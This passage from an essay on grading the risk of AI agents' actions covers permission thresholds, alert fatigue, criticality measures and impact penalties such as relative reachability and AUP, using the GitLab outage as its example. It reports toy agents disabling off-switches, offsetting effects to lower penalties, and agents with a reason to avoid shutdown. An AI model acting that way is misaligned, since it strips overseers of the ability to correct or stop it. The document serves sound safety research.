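Asking is worthwhile when the probability of disaster exceeds the cost of asking divided by the loss it would prevent. With these figures, the threshold is 50/1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a similar principle, known as Chow's rule, for programs that can decline to classify a difficult case. If a mistake costs 1, the program should decline when its chance of being wrong is at least the cost of declining. Someone who knows only that a deletion is coming puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000, which is above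 the threshold, so they should ask every time, even about a directory of temporary files, where someone who could see the contents would put the chance far below the threshold.

The total of 1,049 assumes that recognizing the dangerous state is free and never goes wrong, which is not true of real checks.

### When a grade for the command is enough

If a command's expected harm is less than the trouble of asking even in the worst context, it should be run without asking in every context. Printing the date is an example. An administrator can sometimes create this condition by removing an account's permission to alter valuable data.

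For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its AI model Claude rate a sample of 998,481 actions by AI agents, such as running code or sending a message, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This suggests that dangerous commands are a small minority of what agents do, but reversible actions can still have serious effects. GitLab could restart its service after the outage, but its users had lost the use of it for most of a day. Anthropic also had to examine the actions in isolation, so the ratings could miss danger that had built up over earlier steps.

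A context-free grade also works if the context stays the same, because the command then has only one expected harm and the grade can equal it. GitLab had a staging environment, where engineers tried out changes on a copy of the production database, and a scheduled job replaced the copy every 24 hours. Deleting that copy would normally mean losing some testing time, so "deletions on staging are low-risk" was a good rule on most days.

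A rule that treated deletions on staging as safe would have been a bad one on the night of GitLab's outage. The production data was gone and the backups were missing, so GitLab rebuilt its service from the staging database, which an engineer had happened to refresh that afternoon. For several hours, staging held one of the best surviving copies of the data, although nothing about staging itself had changed. Guaranteeing that a deletion there is harmless is therefore harder than it looks, because the harm can depend on events elsewhere.

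Finally, a worst-case grade is good enough if false alarms do little harm. Shooting instructors teach people to treat every gun as if it were loaded. Most guns that people handle at home or in a shop are probably empty, so the assumption is usually wrong, but following the rule only stops people from doing things they have little need to do, such as pointing an empty gun at a friend.

False alarms are a problem in hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about drugs that can interact dangerously. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* (Chou, Boyce and colleagues, 2021) reports that most systems look only at the pair of drugs and not at the patient. Clinicians override up to 90% of the warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 6,551 overrides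 of 7,098 warnings at a hospital in Medina in 2020.

A doctor who overrides a warning may still act on it. In Medina, the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. But Chou and colleagues also cite a study of a large US health system in which fewer than half of the overrides of high-priority warnings were appropriate. Patients came to harm more often after inappropriate overrides (9.4%) than after appropriate ones (4.3%).

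Similar behaviour would remove most of the benefit of asking about the 1,000 deletions. If the reviewer approves nine requests in ten without reading them, always asking has an expected cost of 50,000 + 999 + 900,000 = 950,999, barely better than never asking. The reviewer is less likely to stop reading if most of the requests deserve attention, and selecting those requests requires context. One hospital restricted its warnings about drugs that raise potassium to patients whose recent blood tests showed a potassium level of at least 5 millimoles per litre. According to Chou and colleagues, this cut the warnings that interrupted doctors by 92.8%, with no statistically significant change in how many patients developed dangerously high potassium.

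### Reporting the spread as well as the average

A compromise is to keep a single score for an action but add a second number for how much the risk varies. Anthropic's study grouped similar actions into clusters and gave only the mean risk of each, on a scale from 1 to 10. The mean for deploying fixes to live web applications was 3.6. Every deployment could have been moderately risky, or four in five could have rated 2 and one in five 10. Anthropic acknowledged that its averages "can obscure deployments at the frontier".

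Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a score for AI agents' actions that reports both numbers. An AI model, with corrections from people, rates the action from 0 to 1 in each relevant context. It does so separately for several dimensions, such as privacy, consent and whether anyone can undo the action. The score is a weighted average of all these ratings. With a single dimension, it reduces to

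γ = 100 × Σₖ pₖ rₖ,

where rₖ is the rating in context k, pₖ is the weight of that context, and the weights add up to 1. The concentration figure is 200 times the standard deviation of the ratings. Since ratings between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, it also runs from 0 to 100.

Some invented cases show how the two numbers behave.

| Ratings of the action | Average γ | Concentration |
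|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in each of ten equally weighted contexts | 10 | 0 |
| 1 in one of the ten, 0 in the other nine | 10 | 60 |
| 1 in a context with weight 0.001, 0 otherwise | 0.1 | 6.3 |
| 0.06 in half of the contexts, 0 in the other half | 3 | 6 |

An action that is slightly risky everywhere can have the same average as one that is as bad as possible in a tenth of its contexts. The concentration figure distinguishes the two, and Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review of the outliers when the average is low and the variance is high. However, their sample thresholds use only the average and allow automatic approval of anything below 30, so an agent that followed them alone would approve both actions.

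A rare catastrophe barely raises either number. The action in the third row has one disastrous case in a thousand, like the 1,000 deletions, but its concentration is about the same as that of the trivial action in the last row, and its average is lower. Its standard deviation is small because the catastrophe has so little weight and no rating can exceed 1. Dividing the standard deviation by the average would help, since the result is about 32 for the rare catastrophe and 1 for the trivial action. Reporting the highest rating alongside the average would be simpler.

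The score also depends on what people enter as contexts. In *AURA*'s sample case, an agent is about to submit a sign-up form, and the contexts are facts about that occasion, namely that the website is untrusted and that it is evening. The action scores 58, so the agent first asks the user to confirm the email address and checks the user's identity. But averaging over facts that are all true at once can understate the danger. If the untrusted site rated 0.9 and the evening 0.1, equal weights would give 50, in the medium band, even though the hour doesn't make the site safer.

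Satta Chiris and Mishra do not test whether the scores predict harm. Their system stores a separate rating for each context and can attach a safeguard to one context alone. An agent that knows its context could use that context's rating instead of the average, which would amount to using c(s, a).

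## Measuring how critical a state is

A measure of the form c(s, a) requires an estimate of what will happen if an actor issues command a in state s. Reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error, is largely about making such estimates. But researchers in the field usually treat criticality as a property of the state rather than the command, and ask how much the agent's choice of action matters in that state.

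### States, actions and values

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent is in a state s and picks an action a, such as "turn left". In this field, an action is an option described without its surroundings, so it corresponds to a command. After the action, the world moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy π(a | s) is the probability that it picks a in s.

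The return is the sum of all the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. If the only rewards are penalties for harm, Q(s, a) is the negative of the expected discounted harm.

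Q depends on the actor because it includes everything the agent does afterwards. Turning onto an icy road has a different value if a rally driver will drive the rest of the way than if a learner will.

### How far apart the options are

When a driving instructor tells a pupil to watch out, without saying whether to brake or steer, the pupil learns that the state is critical but not what to do about it. Spielberg and Azaria (2019), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, used this example to introduce a grade from 0 to 1, proportional to the variance of Q across the available actions. With k actions whose average value is m, the variance is

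Varₐ Q(s, a) = (1/k) Σₐ (Q(s, a) − m)².

Spielberg and Azaria first computed Q for the best possible policy. Their 2022 paper, *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that requirement because they wanted human trainers to grade how critical a state is, and a trainer often doesn't know the best policy.

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, reached the same formula by another route. They asked how much of the uncertainty about the return disappears once the agent has chosen. They called this the state's importance:

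SI(s) = Var(R | s) − Eₐ[Var(R | s, a)] = Varₐ Q(s, a).

The second equality is the law of total variance. The formula measures how much the return varies because of the choice of action, excluding variation due to chance. If every action leads to the same coin toss, the return varies a great deal but the importance is zero. Karino and colleagues gave every action equal weight. In a maze divided by a line of cliffs with one gap, importance was highest in the gap. An agent that mostly stopped experimenting in the most important tenth of states learned the shortest path in a median of 6,450 steps, compared with 22,815 for ordinary training.

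Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help people judge when to take over from a robot. They called a state critical if acting at random would do much worse there than acting optimally, that is, if

maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/k) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t

for some threshold t. They also offered a test that doesn't use Q. A state is critical if the policy strongly prefers a few actions, which means that its entropy, −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s), is low. This works only if the agent behaves randomly when nothing is at stake, so they trained theirs with a bonus for randomness. Ordinary training can produce an agent that nearly always does the same thing in a given state, and the entropy test would then count every state as critical.

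The simplest measure is the gap between the best and the worst action, which *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) credits to Amir and Amir. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses this gap as a baseline for choosing which scenes to show people in a summary of an agent's behaviour.

### A driver on a straight road

A car on a straight, empty road seems to be in no critical state. Yet the driver could turn the wheel sharply and hit a wall. Spielberg and Azaria raised this case in 2022 without attaching numbers to it. Suppose that Q is 10 for driving straight on, 10 for a slight correction and −100 for a swerve. The average is −26.7, and with equal weights the variance is

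(36.7² + 36.7² + 73.3²) / 3 ≈ 2,689.

Spielberg and Azaria suggested weighting each option by the probability that the agent takes it, which they thought might be closer to what people regard as critical. If the driver swerves 1% of the time, the average is 8.9 and the variance is

0.99 × 1.1² + 0.01 × 108.9² ≈ 120.

So the same road is less than a twentieth as critical once we account for who is driving. The weighted measure depends on the actor as well as the state.

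The version with equal weights has a different problem. It depends on how finely we describe the actions, as the accident rates for deletions did. If we divide "slight correction" into 98 separate corrections, each worth 10, there are 100 options and only one is a swerve. The variance falls from 2,689 to 120, although neither the road nor the driver has changed. The gap between the best and average options also falls, from 36.7 to 1.1, while the gap between the best and worst stays at 110.

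How critical a state is also depends on the actor's skill. Spielberg and Azaria note that a position from which a basketball player could try a three-point shot is less critical for a novice, who will probably miss, than for a professional. The player's skill changes the value of the shot, so the measure would still depend on the actor even if it gave every option equal weight.

### Replacing the agent's choices at random

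Variance can also rank states in the wrong order. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has 21 options and its policy picks the best, worth 100. If the other 20 are all worth −100, choosing at random instead lowers the value by about 190 on average, and the variance of the options' values is about 1,814. If the 21 options are evenly spaced from −100 to 100, choosing at random lowers the value by only 100 on average, but the variance is higher, at about 3,667.

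They therefore measured the cost directly. Their "true criticality" is the expected loss of return if, starting at time t, the agent takes n random actions in place of its own and then goes back to its policy:

C(t, n; π) = E[R | π throughout] − E[R | n random actions from t, then π].

The result is in units of reward, which in a game are roughly points. To estimate it, Grushin and colleagues saved a video game at a chosen moment, let the agent play on, and replayed the game from that moment at least ten times with random actions in place of the agent's. They did this for runs of 1 to 32 random actions, in two Atari games with two agents each. Collecting the data took about a week on one machine, so the method is far too slow to give warnings during play.

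For live use, they estimated criticality with a quick substitute. Depending on the agent, this was the gap between the highest and lowest action values or between the logarithms of the highest and lowest action probabilities. They used 1,000 sampled moments for each agent to work out how large the true criticality was likely to be for each value of the substitute. From this they calculated a *safety margin*, the number of random actions an agent can take with about 95% confidence that its expected loss will stay within a chosen tolerance.

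Grushin and colleagues looked at the moment just before the agent's destruction in each of 100 games of Beamrider, a shooting game. The substitute measure ranked 47% of these moments in its top 5% for an agent trained with the A3C algorithm, and 22% for one trained with APE-X. At a tolerance of 1 unit of reward, the A3C agent's safety margin averaged 9.2 random actions over the whole game but 2.5 one step before destruction. They suggest that supervising 5% of the A3C agent's decisions could prevent almost half of its losses. They did not test this with human supervisors, and a warning one step before destruction may come too late.

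By the paper's definition, true criticality should be low just before an agent destroys itself, because random actions would do no worse than the ones it has chosen. But the substitute measure stays high, because the agent learned its values from many similar moments in which the right choice did matter. The substitute was therefore useful partly because it departed from the definition.

The straight-road example shows how badly the definition can fail for a bad driver. In the table, the three values of Q stay fixed and only the driver's chance of swerving at this step changes.

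| Chance of swerving | Expected return | Variance weighted by the policy | True criticality (n = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 36.7 |
| 1% | 8.9 | 120 | 35.6 |
| 99% | −98.9 | 120 | −72.2 |
| 100% | −100 | 0 | −73.3 |

A driver who is certain to crash makes the state look better than safe, because almost any other action would be an improvement. The weighted variance is 120 both for a driver who swerves once in a hundred times and for one who swerves ninety-nine times in a hundred. It measures how much the outcome still depends on the agent's choice, so it is zero when the agent is certain to choose disaster. The expected return column is the relevant one for a supervisor deciding how much to trust the driver.

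Grushin and colleagues considered comparing random actions with the best possible policy instead of the agent's own. Criticality would then depend only on the state of the environment. They rejected the idea as impractical because finding the best policy may be intractable. Even if it were easy, I doubt a supervisor would want this measure, because the actual agent may not recover from a mistake as well as the best policy would.

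### Language models and robots

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CARL*, applied these ideas to an AI agent that answers questions by searching the web. At each of 294 states, they drew alternative actions from the agent's own policy, let the agent finish from each one without further randomness, and took the standard deviation of the final rewards. In over half of the states, the choice of action made almost no difference to the reward, while about 10% had a standard deviation above 0.4. Choosing a search term or a page to open mattered more than summarizing a page or writing the answer.

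Shen and colleagues found that critical states had higher entropy, the reverse of the rule Huang and colleagues used. The two are compatible because Huang and colleagues rewarded their agents for acting randomly where this did little harm, so a firm preference was a sign that the choice mattered. Shen and colleagues instead interpret high entropy as hesitation between plausible options. Their definition also ties the lowest entropy to low criticality, because resampling an agent's action changes nothing if it always takes the same one. *DiVeR* (2026) similarly uses disagreement among a robot policy's candidate actions as a sign of criticality. All such measures will rate a state as low in criticality when the agent is confidently wrong.

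Resampling an agent's actions can change the final reward through luck as well as through the choice of action. *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a batch of runs in which an AI agent lacked a tool it needed and correctly held off every time, yet its final reward still varied between 0 and 1 because of what happened later. The paper therefore samples several actions at the same point and several continuations of each action, and keeps only the variance due to the action.

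For a version of Google's Gemma model, that variance was 0.0267 at the turn after the missing tool became available and 0.0103 at the turn before. Training the model on the later turn raised its accuracy from 14% to 28.3%, while training it on the earlier one lowered accuracy to 9.5%. Chen and colleagues also saw an improvement when they trained a different model, Nemotron, on the earlier turn, though they did not run a matched comparison of the two turns. They define a critical state relative to a policy and conclude that the turn worth training on depends on the model and its configuration as well as the task. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly counts a state as critical if changing the policy there gains a lot, and in one experiment a state became critical because the starting policy was flawed.

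For robots that learn by copying an expert, the likeliest mistakes are small ones. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, accordingly ignore wild actions and look for the worst small error. If the expert's movement is a, their measure is

C(s) = max F(s, a + δ) − F(s, a), over all errors δ no larger than ε,

where F is a learned estimate that rises with the chance of failure. On the straight road this gives zero, provided that ε allows slight corrections but not swerves. That seems right for a robot whose errors are small and wrong for one that might malfunction.

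Ciftci and colleagues retrained robots with extra weight on the states that scored highest on their measure of criticality. Across four simulated tasks, including stacking cubes and hammering a nail, the average success rate was 61.5%, compared with 49.2% when they weighted states by the variance of Q, 46.0% when they used the gap between the best and average actions, and 48.5% with no weighting. As a robot reaches for a hammer, for instance, their score peaks just before the grasp, when a slight misalignment can make the hammer fall. The two older measures don't identify that moment as critical because they depend on actions the robot would never take.

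### What the grades leave out

All of these are grades for a moment, and a supervisor usually has to rule on a particular command. Someone who stopped every command in a critical state would have kept GitLab's engineer from listing the primary server's files as well as from deleting them. Once we have Q, though, we can grade the command too, by how much worse it is than the best alternative:

loss(s, a) = max_b Q(s, b) − Q(s, a),

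where b runs over all the options. On the straight road this is 0 for driving on, 0 for a slight correction and 110 for a swerve. Shen and colleagues do something similar when they train their agent, except that they compare each action with what the agent would achieve on average.

A state can also be dangerous without being critical. If every option leads to the same disaster, the options have equal values and the spread between them is zero, so a company whose last disk is certain to fail whatever anyone does is not in a critical state. These measures also give the same score to a harm and a missed gain of the same size. Options worth 110, 110 and 0 have the same variance as the driver's 10, 10 and −100, because adding 100 to each value doesn't change the differences between them.

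Q can also be hard to obtain. Grushin and colleagues could replay a game as often as they liked, but nobody can restore a company's live database and its customers to 23:29 to try random commands. Learned estimates can replace replays if they are good enough. Ciftci and colleagues tested this by introducing errors at the moments rated critical by their measure. With estimates from halfway through training, these errors did no more damage than errors at random moments in three of the four tasks. Ciftci and colleagues suggest learning the scores in a simulator, which would avoid harmful failures but requires the simulator to resemble the real world.

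Finally, Q is only as good as the reward. Imagine an agent that maintains GitLab's servers and earns reward for freeing disk space. Wiping the primary server would have had an excellent action value, and listing its files would have had a much lower one. Better estimates of Q would not help, because the error is in the reward that Q accurately reflects. A designer could add penalties for losing databases and for every other loss they could think of, or could penalize the agent for changing the world at all.

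## Measuring impact against a baseline

Impact measures are attempts to penalize an agent for large side effects without listing them. Such a measure compares the world after the agent acts with a *baseline*, the course of events that the designer takes as a reference, and charges the agent for the difference. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

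r(s, a) − β · d(s′, b),

where r is the reward for the task, s′ is the state that follows action a, b is the baseline state, d measures how far s′ deviates from b, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty has to allow effects that the task requires. An agent crossing a room might break a vase that stands on the shortest route, while an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Both changes are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible changes would rule out omelettes. A penalty lets the agent break the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but still deters it from breaking the vase to save a few seconds.

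Since d depends on the state and the action, an impact measure has the form c(s, a). But its grades also depend on the baseline, which somebody has to choose.

### What the agent can still reach

One way to define d is by how easily the agent could return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves, where N is the number of steps the agent needs. At γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. An unreachable state has a reachability of 0. The penalty could then be 1 − R(s′; b).

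This penalty ignores the size of the damage. Once the agent has broken one vase it can never return to the baseline, so the penalty is already at its maximum and breaking 99 more vases costs nothing. *Relative reachability* addresses this by averaging over every state x that the world could be in:

d(s′, b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s′; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. The formula measures how much harder states have become to reach, on average, and ignores any that have become easier.

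This penalty can miss most of the damage. Suppose a room has 100 vases, nothing else in it can change, and γ is 1, so distance doesn't matter. Breaking one vase puts half of all the combinations of broken and intact vases out of reach, since that vase is intact in half of them. Breaking a second removes half of the rest. The penalty is 0.5 after one vase, 0.75 after two and 0.999 after ten, so the other 90 vases add almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which would require finding out what people value.

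One test of relative reachability used a small grid where a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, and it cannot be moved again. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can push it back later. Neither route allows an exact return to the starting position, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Agents with the simple penalty took the short route, while agents with relative reachability took the longer one.

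### A vase on a conveyor belt

In another of these grids, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. Its designer could choose any of these baselines:

- the *starting state*, which is the world as it was when the agent began
- *inaction*, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything
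- *stepwise inaction*, which is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

As a simplified example, suppose the agent has ten steps and gets a penalty of 1 for each step that leaves the vase on course for a different outcome than in the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the baseline outcome is an intact vase.

| What the agent does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
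|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase alone | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it off at step 1 and keeps it off | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Takes it off at step 1 and puts it back at step 2 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

Under the inaction baseline, an agent that has already collected its reward can cut its penalty from 10 to 1 by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Researchers call this *offsetting*. In the experiments, relative reachability with the inaction baseline produced offsetting when γ was below 1. It did not when γ was 1, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty.

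The starting state seems the best baseline for the vase example because it encourages the agent to save the vase, but it can make the agent interfere in other settings. Krakovna and colleagues also tested a sushi restaurant environment, where a belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, and the starting state contains an uneaten dish, so an agent using relative reachability with this baseline took the sushi off the belt to stop anyone from eating it. With either kind of inaction baseline, the agent left the dish alone.

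A stepwise inaction baseline penalizes the agent once for rescuing the vase and not for leaving it alone afterwards, but it misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing in that step would have led to the same result. To catch such effects, the designer has to compare the predicted future after the agent's latest action with the predicted future after doing nothing, assuming in both that the agent stays idle from then on.

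The same physical events occur in each row of the table, yet the penalty ranges from 0 to 10. So when a supervisor calls an action "high-impact", the label means little unless it is clear what the alternative was.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the ability to reach states with the ability to achieve goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value of action a for the i-th auxiliary goal if the agent pursued that goal as well as possible from then on, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

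penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

and the agent's total reward is r(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the scale stops the result from depending on the units in which the designer measures the goals. The scale varies with the state, so a loss of 1 counts for more where the agent could have achieved 2 than where it could have achieved 20.

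Turner and colleagues assume that designers will sometimes specify the wrong task and correct it later. A correction is useless if the agent has already broken the equipment that the right task needs. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many goals will probably keep its ability to pursue the right one too, even if the right one is not among them.

For example, if two auxiliary goals both need the files in a directory and each is worth 10 when the agent does nothing, the scale is 20.

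| Deletion of the directory | Each goal afterwards | Penalty | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a backup that the agent can restore | 9 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Without a backup | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| With a backup that only other people can restore | 0 | 20 | 1 |

In the last row, the agent lacks the credentials to restore the backup and can't get anyone to do it. People could still recover the files within minutes, so the company has lost little, but the agent receives the same penalty as if the files were gone for good. An agent with the credentials would receive a tenth of that penalty for running the same command on the same machine. The AUP penalty therefore depends on the actor as well as the state, because it measures what this particular agent can still do.

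AUP also penalizes gains in ability. If the agent took over an administrator's account and the value of each auxiliary goal rose from 10 to 15, the scaled penalty would be 0.5. Turner and colleagues defend this on the grounds that people must remain able to correct the agent, even though a more capable agent could presumably do the right task better. Suppose the agent would be switched off if it did nothing. A switched-off agent achieves nothing, so disabling the switch greatly raises the value of almost every auxiliary goal compared with doing nothing. A penalty for losses alone would not apply to these gains.

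Krakovna and colleagues found the same with relative reachability and an inaction baseline. Agents penalized only for losing the ability to reach states disabled the off switch, while agents penalized for any change in that ability did not. The researchers warn that penalizing gains can also stop an agent from making changes that people want. A gain in ability harms nobody by itself, so the penalty on gains is closer to a measure of hazard than of risk.

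### Tests in small grids

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grids, each with a different trap. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, for at most 20 steps. Completing the task earned 1 point, and causing a side effect subtracted 2 points, a penalty the agent never saw. Each trial used 30 random auxiliary goals that assigned every state a value between 0 and 1, so they didn't single out crates or people as important.

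| Agent | Crate stuck in a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Putting the vase back | Blocking a moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
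| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, model-free | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, full version | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The full version used the stepwise baseline and a perfect model of the grid to look nine steps ahead. The pallet was on its way to a person, and the agent was supposed to let it through.

Turner and colleagues also varied the number of random goals and found that five could be enough. They reason that if abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of goals before finding one that resembled "avoid side effects". A crate stuck in a corner apparently interferes with many goals at once.

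The model-free agent, which learned by trial and error and did not look ahead, failed when the effect was delayed. It was shut down after two steps unless it disabled the switch within that time. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because an agent pursuing that goal would disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would make it 250. The model-free agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, but then it never finished a task that ended with reaching a goal square.

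These are toy worlds whose designers knew the right answers. Krakovna and colleagues, for example, chose the β that gave the best result on a performance score hidden from the agent. Somebody deploying an agent in a real company would not have that score. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that AUP also works, without making agents worse at their tasks, in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live and die by fixed rules.

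### Impact that matters to almost anyone

The success with random goals suggests that some changes matter regardless of an agent's goals. In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) describes impact as "in the eye of the beholder", since a traffic jam matters a lot to late commuters and little to everyone else. But Turner also distinguishes *objective impact*, which matters to almost any agent in the affected place, from *value impact*, which matters only to agents with particular goals. An asteroid striking the Earth has objective impact on everyone living there. News of people suffering on a distant planet has value impact on those who care about them. A promotion can have both, because the extra money is useful for most purposes while the new duties appeal only to some people.

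This makes risk somewhat more objective, because an evaluator could call the destruction of a power station dangerous without asking each customer what they used the electricity for. Turner's thesis supports this mathematically by proving that, in many environments, most reward functions favour staying switched on, since losing the ability to act is bad for most goals.

However, "objective" here means only independent of goals. Objective impact still depends on the state and on the actor's position in it. A hundred dollars found in the street helps whoever finds it, whatever that person wants, but does nothing for someone on another continent. "Almost any" goal also requires a way of counting goals, which raises the reference class problem again, because goals that assign random values to the squares of a grid are a different population from the goals people have.

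The 5,000 comments lost at GitLab mattered to the people who wrote and read them, but a measure of objective impact alone would rate the loss as small because the comments are useless for most conceivable goals. It would better capture the harm of the 18-hour outage, since a working service is useful for many purposes. The distinction can therefore support a grade for destroying generally useful things, such as money, electricity or access to a machine, but not for destroying things that matter mainly to particular people, such as a family's photographs.

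### Objections and replies

A large impact is not necessarily harmful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Raising the penalty only shuts the plant down. AUP could penalize toxic waste more heavily if its auxiliary goals included ones that need clean water, but the designer would then have to specify what is valuable, a burden that impact measures were supposed to reduce.

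The choice of auxiliary goals raises a related problem, because an agent receives no penalty for destroying customer records if none of those goals involve them. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent on several jobs, such as handling vases, cleaning and making widgets, and using those as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious job. The agent would then be penalized for damaging anything the earlier jobs relied on. This is plausible for a factory whose tasks are known, but it offers little protection to things outside the agent's work.

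Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The agent would therefore not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues propose a better default, such as following the road, but admit that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. At GitLab, doing nothing at 23:00 would have left a secondary server that could no longer catch up.

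People sometimes want an agent to offset its effects. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase. The stepwise inaction baseline with lookahead penalizes the agent for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and gives it no credit for closing the door afterwards. One proposal returns to the inaction baseline, which rewards closing the door, and keeps rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, so that it has no reason to undo its work. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no finished state, and that an agent receiving continuing reward has a reason to avoid being switched off. They prefer to let the agent undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal, which requires a causal model to identify those consequences.

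Finally, the strength of the penalty, λ, is hard to set. In the deletion example, suppose that freeing the disk space earns a reward of 0.5. The agent deletes the directory if 0.5 is greater than λ times the scaled penalty. It deletes even without a backup if λ is below 0.5, and refuses even with one if λ is above 5, so the useful range is 0.5 to 5. If freeing the space earns 2, the useful range is 2 to 20. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes effective. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the designer lowers λ in fixed steps, one step may skip the useful range, and the agent would go from doing nothing to doing damage.

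### Undoing what a language model has done

Several 2026 studies of language-model agents consider whether anyone can undo a particular tool call, a simpler question than the one AUP addresses. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, label every tool as pure, read, write or destructive. An agent can correct a write later but cannot take back a destructive call. They base this distinction on consequences, so sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though it only adds a message to a mailbox. Because the label applies to the tool regardless of context, deleting an obsolete calendar entry requires the same confirmation as deleting an important one.

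*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also takes the current state into account. A person first writes down how each kind of call can be undone. Before the agent makes a call, a program looks for a sequence of undoing steps and checks their conditions against the current records. A step that restores things exactly scores w, the confidence weight the person gave it, a step that only compensates scores w · (1 − loss), and an irreversible effect scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks calls that score below 0.80. For example, if w is 0.95 and a cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.76 and the program blocks the call.

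They tried this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four models that had done worst without the check and fell for the other two. Task reward doesn't measure how much harm the check prevented, so the gains may come partly from blocking calls that weak models should not have made anyway.

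Whether an action can be undone depends on the agent taking it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) counts a change as exactly restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. If only other people can restore the backup, a deletion fails this test and also gets the full penalty under AUP. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with the draft ratings on 75. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who would see a change and who could reverse it.

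Their experiments also reproduced the problem with the starting-state baseline. Going back to the starting state undid other people's work along with the agent's, much as saving the sushi deprived the customer of a meal. Deleting a table the agent had created returned a database to its starting state, but it also erased a row somebody else had added since. Restoring a file from a saved copy could likewise wipe out a colleague's later edits.

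*Revisable by Design* (2026) attributes the difficulty of undoing an action to the tools. According to the paper, a better model or prompt cannot make an irreversible action reversible, but someone can change the tools by adding an undo function or postponing the irreversible step. GitLab's hourly snapshots were a change of this kind.

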